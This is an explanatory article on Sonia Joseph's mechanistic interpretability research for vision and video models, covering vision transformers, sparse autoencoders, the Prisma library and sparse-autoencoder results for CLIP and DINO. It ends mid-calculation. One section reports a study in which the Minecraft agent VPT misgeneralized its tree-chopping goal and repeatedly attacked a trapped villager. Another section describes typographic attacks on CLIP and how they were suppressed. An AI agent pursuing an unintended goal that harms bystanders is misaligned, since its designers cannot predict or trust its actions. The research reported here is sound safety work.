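# Sonia Joseph on mechanistic interpretability for vision models

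## Vision transformers and Joseph's early work, 2021 to 2023

Sonia Joseph is an AI researcher who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, for vision and video models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, describes the aim as understanding the mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. Most of the work so far has dealt with language models. Joseph has studied how far the same methods apply to models that take in images and video, and much of this effort has gone into Prisma, an open-source library for investigating the question.

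On 10 February 2026 Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), gave Joseph's affiliations as FAIR, a research lab within Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mila and McGill University in Montreal. The undated website that Joseph keeps describes a PhD candidate at McGill and Mila who works on Meta's JEPA team and leads the company's interpretability community. (JEPA models learn by predicting the internal representation of a missing part of an image or video, rather than its pixels.)

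### How a vision transformer works

Most of the models in Joseph's work are vision transformers, or ViTs. A transformer, the network design behind modern language models, takes a sequence of vectors called tokens and updates them through a stack of layers. A ViT makes its tokens by cutting an image into square patches.

A vision transformer with patches 32 pixels wide splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches. Each patch holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into one vector, the patch token. The network adds a position embedding to each token because nothing else in the vector marks where in the image the patch came from. It also puts one extra learned vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 50 tokens. Joseph and Nanda explain in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability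 & Open Problems* that the CLS token accrues information from the whole image as it passes through the network.

Each block of the network has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The weight with which token *i* reads from token *j* depends on how well *i*'s query matches *j*'s key:

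weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights in each row positive and scales them to sum to 1. The head's output for token *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With 50 tokens, a head's attention map is a 50 by 50 grid of 2,500 weights, which a person can look at. Halving the patch width to 16 pixels gives 196 patches, 197 tokens and 38,809 weights per head. Joseph and Nanda note that smaller patches raise accuracy but require more computation, and that the maps for 16-pixel patches are already too large for their browser viewer to draw easily.

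The second part of the block is a small network, the MLP, which processes each token separately.

Neither part overwrites the token. Each adds its output to what was there before, so that a token's vector at the end of the network is a sum:

x_final = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

where x₀ is the starting token and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention and MLP of block *k* contributed. This running sum is the residual stream. It is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to interpretability at all. Apart from a normalisation step before the output, the final vector splits cleanly into one contribution per component, and a researcher can ask how much each of them pushed the model towards a given answer. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, a last linear map turns the CLS token's final vector into 1,000 scores. The final vectors of the 49 patch tokens play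 no direct part in the answer.

Two families of ViT recur in Joseph's later work, CLIP and DINO, which differ more in training than in architecture. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. For a batch of *N* images and their *N* captions, training pulls the vectors of the *N* matching pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N mismatched pairs apart. The trained model can classify a picture by comparing it with candidate captions, and what it picks out in an image depends partly on what people write in captions. DINO, which Facebook's AI lab (now Meta's) released the same year, learns from images without labels or captions. A student network looks at one crop of an image and learns to match the output of a teacher network on another crop of the same image. The teacher's weights follow a slow average of the student's.

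### Why single neurons are hard to read

An obvious way to study a vision transformer is to pick one neuron, collect the images that activate it most, and guess what it detects. This sometimes works, but often the images are unrelated and the neuron responds to several different things, which is called polysemanticity.

A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, reading the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and keeping only the positive readings gives the right answer. If the first and second are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1,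 which are weaker but still right. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works well only when features seldom occur together. That is a fair assumption about photographs, since each shows very few of the things a model can recognise.

The two neurons are the axes of the plane. The first takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, and the second takes 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so neither represents just one feature. The features are directions in the plane that no single neuron identifies. The effect is much larger in a space of several hundred dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

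A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to find those directions. Researchers train it on activation vectors collected from the model. Given a vector *x*, it first computes a long list of feature activations *f*, and then rebuilds *x* from them:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The vectors d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary, and *m* is usually many times the length of *x*. *W*, *b* and *c* are learned as well, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

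L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activation and so drives most of the entries of *f* to zero. Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active features, called L0, but that count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so the loss uses the sum of the activations instead. The dictionary vectors have to keep a fixed length, since the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every *f* and lengthening every *d*, without becoming any sparser. The constant λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error, and raising it gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

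In the toy case, an SAE with three dictionary entries could learn the three original directions and describe most activations with one number each. In a real model, nobody knows the correct directions. A low loss means that a few dictionary entries are enough to reconstruct the activations, but it doesn't establish that the model computes with those directions. Testing that requires changing a feature and observing the output.

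In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal*, a post written after a summer of work on SAEs for vision models, Joseph also warns that some studies credit SAEs with relieving superposition "when really they may alleviate mixed selectivity". Mixed selectivity is a neuroscience term for neurons that respond to combinations of variables. A brain or a network can have such neurons even when it has enough dimensions to represent every feature separately, because its features do not line up with its neurons. An SAE could separate those features too, so clean SAE features are poor evidence that the model had too few dimensions. This concern is more about the theory behind SAEs than about their use, and Joseph went on to release SAEs for vision models in 2025.

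### The Inside View, December 2021

Joseph came to this work from neuroscience. The earliest long public conversation in the record is episode 8 of *The Inside View*, a podcast hosted by Michaël Trazzi. Trazzi writes in *About* that the podcast is a place for people to discuss their "inside views" about existential risk from AI. An inside view is a prediction based on the details of a problem rather than on how similar cases turned out. The episode runs for about 85 minutes, and LanguaTalk's *The Inside View* page dates it to 22 December 2021.

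In the episode notes for *The Inside View*, Trazzi introduces Joseph as a graduate student applying machine learning to neuroscience at Mila, with a degree in computational neuroscience from Princeton. Joseph had previously worked on deep learning for neural data at Janelia, a biology research campus in Virginia, and as a language-processing engineer at a startup. Vision interpretability is not among the listed topics. The first half hour is mostly about NFTs, Web 3 and digital copies, and roughly 15 minutes cover machine learning and neuroscience.

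The longest chapter, at nearly 18 minutes, is on the limits of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The standard example is a highly intelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and the notes link to a browser game based on it. People who see limits to the thesis usually accept that such combinations are possible. But some doubt that a capable system must have a stable goal at all, and others argue that knowledge and skill favour some goals over others, making some much harder to instil.

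Two later chapters, "Feedback loops are not safe" and "Another AI Safety aesthetic", also concern safety. For the first, the notes refer listeners to a debate between the alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Trazzi links transcripts for many episodes but not for this one. The chapter titles alone establish that the questions included where the orthogonality thesis stops holding, whether feedback loops can be safe, and whether AI safety could have a different aesthetic, but not which positions Joseph took. LanguaTalk's episode list, which runs to August 2024, has no second conversation with Joseph.

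### Reading a Minecraft agent

The publications on Joseph's website start in 2023, with two workshop papers and the first version of Prisma. One paper is about the geometry of vision transformers. The other, *Mining the Diamond Miner*, is about an agent that plays Minecraft. Joseph wrote it with Artem Zholus, Mohammad Reza Samsami and Blake Richards.

The agent is VPT (Video PreTraining), a 250-million-parameter model that OpenAI published in 2022. Its training began with 70,000 hours of video of people playing the game and continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress towards a diamond pickaxe. Unlike a ViT, VPT processes individual frames with a convolutional network, then processes the sequence of frames with a transformer that has four attention layers of 16 heads each. The attention maps therefore run over time, and a head's attention weights show which past moments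 it reads from.

*Mining the Diamond Miner* reports one attention head that encodes the attack action, the key press a player uses to chop wood, mine stone or hit a creature. The four researchers replaced the head's output with its average value, a test called mean ablation. The scores for attacking shifted, but the agent completed its tasks about as well as before, so a head can evidently carry information about an action without the agent depending on that head.

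A larger team took up the question in *Interpretability in Action* (2024), by Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues. Karolis Jucys ran the main experiments, while Joseph and her co-authors Zholus and Samsami supplied the initial ablation code and advised.

Jucys and colleagues began by asking how VPT keeps to the sequence of subtasks needed to make a diamond pickaxe. This takes it 3 to 10 minutes, on the 2% of attempts that succeed, but its transformer can attend to only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. They overlaid the attention weights of all 64 heads and found that the heads always attend to the last three or four frames. The heads also keep attending to a few key earlier frames for as long as those frames stay within the window. These include frames that show a block of dirt breaking or the pop-up that announces a new stone pickaxe.

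Jucys and colleagues suggest that the recent frames describe the immediate past and the key frames mark the current stage of the task, though they call this speculative. They did show that the agent relies on memory: when they wiped it at every step, the agent struggled to chop a single log and never crafted anything. But the wipe removed both recent and key frames, so the result doesn't establish which the agent needed. Deleting only the key frames would better test whether it needs them.

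Some attention patterns had little to do with the game. One head attends to every fourth frame, and it kept doing so when the researchers fed the agent the same frame 1,000 times in a row, so the rhythm must come from the network itself. An attention map that seems to track events on the screen may not be tracking them, and only an intervention like this one will reveal that.

The 2024 experiments also help explain why removing one head in 2023 left performance almost intact. Jucys and colleagues recorded 300 frames of play and, at each frame, set each of the 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time. In the first layer, the outputs with the most effect belonged to the same head that Joseph's team had found. Zeroing them changed the probability of an attack only when it was neither very high nor very low. When the agent faces a tree, that probability is often above 99.99%, and no single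 ablation made a difference there. Most of the task consists of such clear-cut moments, so removing one head would have little effect on overall performance.

Vision models often rely on incidental cues to recognise objects, so Jucys and colleagues looked for a scene in which something else had the cues of a tree. Minecraft's villagers wear brown, and when they happened to stand under leaves, VPT sometimes attacked them, but they ran off and the attack stopped. The team then penned one villager in with invisible blocks and placed leaves and logs overhead. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 blows.

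They class this as goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that nobody intended. The agent approached, aimed and struck just as it does at a trunk, but its goal is less clear. VPT may have the goal of chopping trees and have mistaken the villager for one, which would be an ordinary recognition error. Or training may have produced a disposition to hit brown upright things under leaves, which in normal play has the same result as chopping trees. Both accounts predict the same behavior, so separating them would require checking whether the network's activations distinguish a villager from a trunk at the moment of the attack. If they do, the fault lies somewhere after recognition.

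Either way, a tester who watched the agent walk up to a tree and chop it at the start of nearly every episode would not learn what it will do to a villager in the same spot. In a preliminary trial, the researchers tried a simple fix, blocking any attack with a probability below 99%. The agent left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass.

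It is unclear how far these findings apply beyond VPT. Jucys and colleagues studied one checkpoint of one agent, and they compare themselves to a biology lab with a single rat. Earlier research on other models had found that changing only the random seed can alter behaviour in unusual situations without affecting normal performance, so a retrained VPT might ignore the villager. The only other agent they tested was STEVE-1, which follows written instructions. In a brief test, they easily got it to chop at village houses, but STEVE-1 is built on VPT, so this is weak evidence that the findings apply to other agents.

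Single episodes can be misleading, even for one agent. In one early trial, VPT received enough logs to build a crafting table, but it picked them up, dropped them and went off to find trees. It did this again only after more than 500 further episodes. Each episode took about 15 minutes of processor time, so the team mostly compared action probabilities on recorded frames instead. If an agent's mechanisms can change unpredictably during training, as the team points out, analysing it by hand will not scale, and researchers will need techniques they can rerun automatically after every significant change to the model.

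## Prisma and the case for interpretability beyond language, 2024

On 13 March 2024 Joseph published a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that introduced Prisma and argued that interpretability had to move beyond language models. Joseph wrote it with Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and created TransformerLens, the language-model library that Prisma adapts.

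The post states the first two of these premises. The conclusion also needs the other two:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, will be multimodal, handling images, video or sound as well as text.
2. Interpretability research outside language lags behind research on language models.
3. Understanding a model's internal mechanisms helps to make it safe.
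4. Methods from language models will not carry over unless somebody works on the other kinds of model directly.

The conclusion is that developing interpretability beyond language, with shared tools and a community to use them, is "crucial for safety and alignment".

The first premise looks secure, since multimodal models have only spread since Joseph pointed to Sora, Gemini and Claude 3, all then new. But a model that accepts images does not necessarily do anything dangerous in the part that processes them. In a common design, a vision transformer turns the picture into vectors and a language model handles all the later processing. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, including Joseph and Nanda, studied a version of this design in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025). In that version, both models stay frozen and training adjusts only a linear map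 between them. Researchers who fully understood the vision half of such a system would know what information it extracts from images, but perhaps little about the system's planning.

The second premise is well supported. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a substantial gap between what researchers know about language models and what they know about multimodal ones. Neo, Zheng and colleagues still found in *Spectra* (July 2026) that tools for vision-language models lagged behind those for text.

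The most direct objection was to the third premise. A reader commenting on *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability* argued that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, so it was odd to call new domains crucial. The reader compared this to fusion power, where plants will eventually have to be built in many countries but the main obstacle is getting fusion to work at all. The reader also doubted the fourth premise, seeing no reason why methods that solved the problem for language would fail for images. Joseph mostly agreed and replied that the comment might influence how to present the project in future.

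A second reader offered different reasons to study vision. Image models are much smaller than comparably impressive language models. For some, the correct output is known exactly. An image autoencoder, for example, should return the image it received. Researchers who study language are also tempted to look only for concepts that already have names, when a network may rely on useful patterns that nobody has named.

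Joseph suggested that language might be the special case, related to other modalities roughly as ordinary algebra is to abstract algebra. People have already divided the world into words, so a model trained on text inherits categories that people understand. DINO, trained without captions, might divide images into categories that no human language has. Joseph called these points intuitions that still needed formalising. They are a decent reason to expect new science from vision models, but they don't show that safety depends on that science.

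### How far the methods carry over

Joseph answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether multimodal interpretability really differs from language interpretability. Multimodal and language models are both transformers with a residual stream, so many techniques work on both with little change. The difficulties come from a few differences in the models' inputs and in what they learn to do.

A language model's attention is causal, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In a 50-token sequence, this leaves 1,275 of the 2,500 attention weights in use, and information moves only forward. A ViT uses all 2,500, so information can pass both ways between any two patches. Some concepts from language models therefore have no direct definition in a ViT. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, but image patches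 have no natural sequence. Joseph lists the search for a visual counterpart as an open problem.

ViTs also differ from language models in where they are trained to make predictions. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so a researcher can read a prediction off any of them. A ViT trained for classification makes one prediction, from the CLS token, and training doesn't require the classifier to produce meaningful predictions from the patch tokens.

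Vision models have no fixed vocabulary. A language model chooses among perhaps 50,000 tokens, which serve as labels for its internal vectors. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a makeshift substitute. One ViT labelled a group of children "abaya", a kind of robe, and Joseph suspects it did so because of their ethnicity.

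Even the unit of analysis is a design choice, because the engineer sets the patch size. A single large patch can contain an ear, some fur and part of a sofa.

Vision transformers learn from many different objectives, including classification, matching captions, and filling in hidden patches. In 2024 Joseph left open whether these produce different internal structure. In *IRIS* (2026), Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues tested this for one simple property, the orientation of stripes. They showed models striped patterns at 36 angles and measured, layer by layer, how closely the distances between internal vectors matched the differences in angle. In the DINO models, the match stayed strong to about 60% of their depth. In AIMv2, which learns by predicting an image piece by piece, it collapsed within the first tenth. In a masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden patches, it was still rising at the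 last layer. Size made little difference in most families. The models also differed in training data, but after a separate comparison among CLIP-style models, Mohan and colleagues concluded that the objective matters most. A result from one vision transformer therefore needs checking in others before anyone generalizes from it.

### Prisma's first results

The post demonstrates three methods that come from language models. The logit lens takes a token's vector partway through the network and passes it straight to the final classifier, as if the remaining blocks did not exist:

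scores(i, k) = W · norm(xᵢ after block k) + b

*W* and *b* are the classifier's trained weights, and *norm* is the normalisation step before it. In normal use, *i* is always the CLS token and *k* is the last block. Joseph applied the formula to every patch and drew each patch's top class as an emoji. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the patches on the cat were labelled cat and those on the toilet were labelled toilet. This produced a rough segmentation map, although the network had only learned to give one label per image. The map contains errors, such as a bagel in the middle of a green apple. Joseph notes that Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) had already obtained segmentation masks from CLIP by a related method, so the new part was finding the effect in a plain classifier.

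Running the lens block by block suggests how the network reaches its decision, though the results may be misleading. In one example, the network detects an animal just before block 9 but classifies it as a dog, and classifies it as a cat only before block 10. A reader noted that the lens did badly in early layers, and Joseph replied that the layers may not share the same coordinates. If so, an early layer could already represent the cat in a form that the final classifier can't read. The "tuned lens", which trains a separate translation for each block, would help to show whether the network recognizes the cat late or already represented it earlier. Joseph lists it among the next steps.

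The second method is to look at attention maps. Many in the first layer are geometric, and Joseph named a Corner Head, an Edges Head and a Modulus Head. The network receives the 7 × 7 grid of patches as a flat list, in which the patch directly below another comes seven places later, so it has to learn about rows, columns and corners from its position embeddings. Such a head may carry little information about the picture, like the VPT head that kept its rhythm on a frozen frame. Kim, Kim and colleagues later reached a compatible result in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They analysed about 6,600 SAE features across all layers and found specialised ones for curves and for spatial position.

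The third method, activation patching, is the only one that intervenes in the model's computation. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda explained it using questions about which sports Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth play. A researcher runs the model on the Babe Ruth question but replaces one component's activations with those from the Michael Jordan question. If the answer changes to basketball, that component carries the relevant knowledge.

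Joseph used an image of a tabby cat and a Border collie, which the ViT classified as "tabby cat". The prediction changed to "Border collie" when Joseph patched only the vector that head 4 in layer 11 had gathered for the CLS token. The head attends to the cat's ears and face, which fits the idea that it supplies evidence for the cat.

### Why one image does not make a circuit

A circuit is a part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use a standard definition. They treat the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between heads and MLPs, and call a set of edges C faithful if

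performance(whole model) − performance(C alone) ≤ ε

for some small ε, where "C alone" means that every edge outside C carries activations from a corrupted input. The cat-dog switch is a different kind of test. It changes one component and leaves the rest of the network running, so it can show that the head matters to this answer but not which other parts produce it.

The model's answer for this image is also unusually easy to flip. With made-up scores of 10.2 for "tabby cat" and 10.0 for "Border collie", any component that shifted the balance by more than 0.2 would change the answer. Patching every other head in turn would show whether others have the same effect. If layers are counted from zero, as in TransformerLens, layer 11 is the last block of a 12-block model, so the head may be passing on a result computed in earlier layers.

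Nanda gave Wiblin a related warning from language models. Researchers seemed to have edited a model's knowledge so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later work indicated that the edit had added a signal strong enough to override the original fact, which was still there. Researchers therefore can't tell from a changed output alone what an intervention did.

Joseph doesn't claim to have found the circuit. The list of open problems includes whether the head also determines the prediction for other images with both cats and dogs, and what the full circuit is "according to the rigorous definition". To find circuits for whole classes, Żukowska and colleagues used 128 correctly classified images per class. On a standard ViT, they kept nearly all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. But circuits found for the same class from different samples overlapped only partly, with Jaccard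 scores of 0.6 to 0.8. (Two circuits of 100 edges that share 75 of them score 0.6.) Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the model has several partly redundant routes to the same answer. If 128 images don't identify a single circuit for a class, one image is unlikely to.

Their work is also a good test of "Yes and no". In text, a researcher can corrupt an input by swapping one name for another. An object in an image covers many patches, so Żukowska and colleagues used images in which software had removed the object and filled in a plausible background. With these images, a circuit-finding procedure developed for language models worked well. Two faster language-model methods, which estimate the effect of patching from gradients, did not work well. One performed close to random pruning, and the other needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy.

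### The library and its users

Prisma's central piece is HookedViT, a wrapper that gives each intermediate activation in a vision transformer a named access point, where researchers can record or replace its value. In March 2024 it supported standard ViTs, a small version of CLIP and one video transformer. By the time Joseph, Suresh and colleagues described the library in *Prisma* (2025), it covered more than 75 models, including the video models ViViT and V-JEPA. It also had automated circuit discovery and tools for training SAEs.

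The project also trained its own small ViTs for researchers who want a model simple enough to explain completely. The accuracies below come from Joseph's repository guide, *ViT Prisma*, and are for the versions with 16-pixel patches. dSprites is a dataset of simple shapes.

| Blocks | ImageNet, attention and MLP | ImageNet, attention only | dSprites, attention and MLP | dSprites, attention only |
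|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 11% | 53.5% | 45.9% |
| 2 | 23% | 16% | 99.6% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 28% | 17% | 100% | 77.4% |
| 4 | 33% | 17% | 100% | 99.1% |

Even the best of these models misclassifies two out of three ImageNet images, so its mechanisms may have little in common with those of a full-size model. The dSprites models look like better candidates for a complete explanation. A model with MLPs nearly solves the task with two blocks, while an attention-only model needs four, and a researcher could try to find out what the MLPs contribute.

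The packaged version of Prisma fell behind the code. In April 2025, Safety CLI's *Vit-prisma* page still listed version 0.1.4, from 10 March 2024, as the latest release. Development continued in the repository, where the guide recommended installing from source for the newest features but warned that these might not be fully tested. Prisma had a modest following at first, with 179 GitHub stars, 19 forks and nine contributors listed on Snyk's *vit-prisma* page about nine months after that release. In *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs*, one contributor, Stevinson (2025), described improving the SAE evaluation and CLIP support, and using Prisma to study how adversarial attacks affect a model's features.

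The 2024 Prisma roadmap defined success as a "renaissance" in multimodal interpretability, which might take the form of a run of papers, posts and code. Some of this has happened. Żukowska and colleagues used the library to adapt the two gradient methods to vision, and Mohan and colleagues name it alongside TransformerLens as "standard infrastructure". *DreamReader* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for image generators, describes Prisma as playing the same role for vision that TransformerLens plays for language, though it calls vision toolkits newer and less unified. Citations are weaker evidence of uptake than experiments run with the code, and none of this shows that Prisma caused the growth in papers.

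Prisma also covers less than the word "multimodal" in its roadmap suggests. Support for Flamingo, a model that gives text answers to questions about images, was on the 2024 task list but unfinished. Neo and colleagues built a separate library for models of this type because they thought the existing tools could do little more than save and probe activations.

### Three methods and their weak points

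Joseph spent the summer of 2024 studying SAEs for vision models at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and then joined Meta's FAIR lab as a visiting researcher on video generation. Most people at FAIR knew little about mechanistic interpretability, while the safety community knew less about vision. Joseph tried to connect the two groups in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, the second post of 2024, and recommended using three families of methods together.

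Circuit methods supply the causal evidence. The circuits can be made of neurons and attention heads or of SAE features, and Joseph wanted Prisma to lead to the second kind, called "sparse feature circuits". Circuit methods don't name the circuits they find, however, and the other two families of methods try to provide those names.

TEXTSPAN, an algorithm by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, labels attention heads using the space that CLIP's image and text encoders share. It records a head's outputs over many images, searches a bank of text descriptions for the one whose vector accounts for the most variation in those outputs, removes that direction, and repeats. The result resembles principal component analysis, except that each direction has an English label, so a head's labels might be mainly colours or locations. The method assumes that a head's outputs use the same coordinates as CLIP's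 final output. Joseph cites evidence that in a 12-layer ViT the two begin to align only around layer 9, so labels for earlier heads are less reliable.

DINO has no text encoder, so researchers need to train one to match the frozen vision model, or train a small adapter that translates DINO's vectors into CLIP's. Joseph notes that the adapter takes less compute but brings in CLIP's biases. This limits the adapter's use for the argument of the first post. If DINO is interesting because it may represent things that people have no words for, translating its vectors into a space learned from captions is likely to lose those things.

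The third family uses a vision-language model to describe the images that activate a neuron most. An image generator can then draw new pictures from the description, and the researcher checks whether they activate the neuron too. Joseph's group tried this and got poor results. In one case, the leaves around some frogs had activated the neuron, but GPT-4 kept describing the frogs. Masking the frogs often left too little context to identify anything. The check is also flawed because a prompt for "a ship" can produce cartoon ships unlike anything in the original data. Captioning models have improved greatly since 2024, which should reduce errors like the one with the frogs but not the mismatch between generated and original images.

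A deeper problem is that a neuron's top-activating images may misrepresent it. Joseph cites a CLIP neuron that encodes different political subjects depending on how strongly it fires, and someone who saw only the top images would miss all but one of them. Joseph proposes sampling images from the whole range of activation. Looking only at the top images also adds to the confusion between superposition and mixed selectivity, because researchers who never look at the middle of the range can't tell how a neuron's meaning changes with its activation.

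Joseph was also unsure whether neurons or SAE features are the right units of analysis. Some research suggests that single neurons are a poor guide to what a network does, and the same could be true of SAE features. For example, a feature that activates on images of pies might play no part in classifying them. In 2024, few studies had compared the two units systematically. Joseph regarded many claims about which layers are interpretable as folklore and was planning a labelled dataset to test them.

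### Nanda's later view

Nanda himself grew more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability in mid-2024, only months after the first post, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. In the July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he described it as one useful tool among many. He now saw a high chance that it would matter moderately, rather than the low chance he had once seen that it would matter enormously. He said models are too complicated for interpretability to guarantee that one is not deceptive, and that no other approach will provide that guarantee either. In his team's experiments, simple linear probes detected harmful prompts better than SAEs did. By December, Nanda (2025) was arguing in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for research whose value can be shown on measurable tasks linked to safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team's statement of the policy,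 recommends trying the simplest methods first and adding complexity only when they fail.

The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Interpretability can help with safety, but "crucial" is hard to defend for a branch of a field that one of its leaders regards as moderately important. The fourth premise is also somewhat weaker, because a probe is a linear classifier on activations and works in much the same way whether attention runs in one direction or both. The more researchers can do with probes, the less they need a separate theory for vision. The case for shared code is stronger, because probing and steering both need the access to activations that HookedViT provides.

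In one respect, methods that examine a model's internals are more necessary for vision than for language. The simplest technique Nanda recommends is reading a model's written reasoning, which a vision encoder doesn't produce.

Defending against typographic attacks, in which words written on an image mislead CLIP about what it shows, is the kind of measurable task he has in mind. *Dyslexify* (2025), by the Prisma contributor Lorenz Hufe and colleagues, does this by removing the contribution of selected attention heads to the CLS token. Żukowska and colleagues instead suppressed the circuit that carries the text. With large lettering, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. By Nanda's standard, the next comparison should be with a single steering direction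 found without any circuit analysis.

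## Sparse autoencoders for CLIP and DINO, 2025

In 2024 Joseph was unsure whether SAE features were better units of analysis than neurons. Two papers from April 2025 provided some evidence on this question. In the Prisma paper, Joseph and colleagues released more than 80 trained SAEs and related models for CLIP-B/32 and DINO-B, two 12-layer vision transformers. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE features can control what CLIP predicts.

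### What the release contains

Joseph's team trained each SAE for one pass through ImageNet. Each SAE turns a vector of 768 numbers into 49,152 features, or 64 per dimension. For CLIP, the team trained separate sets of SAEs on all tokens, on only the CLS token, and on only the patch tokens.

The SAEs come in two variants. The ReLU version uses the sparsity penalty described earlier, which shrinks the activations of all features, including useful ones. The Top-K version avoids this by dropping the penalty. It instead keeps the *k* largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so with *k* = 64, at most 64 of the 49,152 features are active.

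The release also includes transcoders for CLIP. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a large dictionary with few active features, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than reconstructing its own input. It can therefore replace the MLP, which lets a researcher follow a computation through the layer. With a transcoder in place of one MLP, CLIP kept 84% to 98% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides, depending on the layer. The transcoders needed a *k* of 256 to 1,024 to do this.

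### Is vision less sparse than language?

Joseph's team found that SAEs on CLIP had 500 or more active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token for SAEs on the language model GPT-2 Small. They describe the explained variance (the share of the variation in the original vectors that the reconstruction captures) as comparable. They offer four possible explanations.

One possible explanation for CLIP's higher L0 per patch is that images contain more information per token than text does. Another is that CLIP has about 50 tokens per image while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024, so each patch has to carry about 20 times as much of the input. Dividing CLIP's L0 of 500 by 20 gives 25, well within GPT-2's range. This division is only suggestive, because a photograph need not contain as much information as 1,024 tokens of text. A better test would be to train SAEs on CLIP models with smaller patches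 and see whether L0 per patch falls.

The third explanation is that CLS and patch tokens have different roles, so no single level of sparsity suits both. The CLS-only ReLU SAEs use 4% of their dictionary at layer 0 and almost all of it at the last layer, layer 11, as the CLS token takes in more of the image. In the patch SAEs, the share falls from 100% to 56%, though unevenly.

Finally, the training methods come from language models and may not suit vision. The team's own evaluations, all on the residual stream, support this explanation best:

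| SAE | Tokens | Layer | Active features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | CLS | 11 | 386 | 65% |
| Top-K | CLS | 11 | 64 | 84% |
| ReLU | All | 11 | 1,405 | 98% |
| Top-K | All | 11 | 64 | 78% |
| ReLU | Patches | 11 | 829 | 99% |
| ReLU | Patches | 10 | 89 | 72% |

On the CLS token, the Top-K SAE explains more variance than the ReLU SAE with a sixth of the features, so the ReLU SAE was far from the best available trade-off. The last two rows differ mainly in the weight of the penalty, which was 0.0001 at layer 10 and 0.0000003 at layer 11, where it can have had little effect. The CLS-only SAEs also had little data, since one pass through ImageNet provides about 1.28 million CLS vectors, or 26 for each feature in the dictionary.

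Training choices therefore account for part of the gap, but it is unclear how much remains. With 64 features, within GPT-2's range, an SAE can explain 78% of the variance across all of CLIP's tokens at layer 11. Joseph's team notes that some features in their Top-K SAEs still respond to unrelated things, which may mean that *k* should be higher. Settling the question would require training the same kind of SAE on both models and comparing L0 at equal explained variance.

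### Reconstructions that lower the loss

A reconstruction loses information, so putting it back into the model in place of the original vector should make the model's predictions worse. In some layers, Joseph's team found that it made them slightly better. They measured this with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *p* for an image if the model gives the correct class a probability of *p*. The usual summary compares the loss with the SAE inserted to the loss when the layer's output is set to zero:

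recovery = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

For the Top-K CLS SAE at layer 11, this gives

(6.9086 − 6.7578) / (6.9086 − 6.7622) = 0.1508 / 0.1464 ≈ 103%

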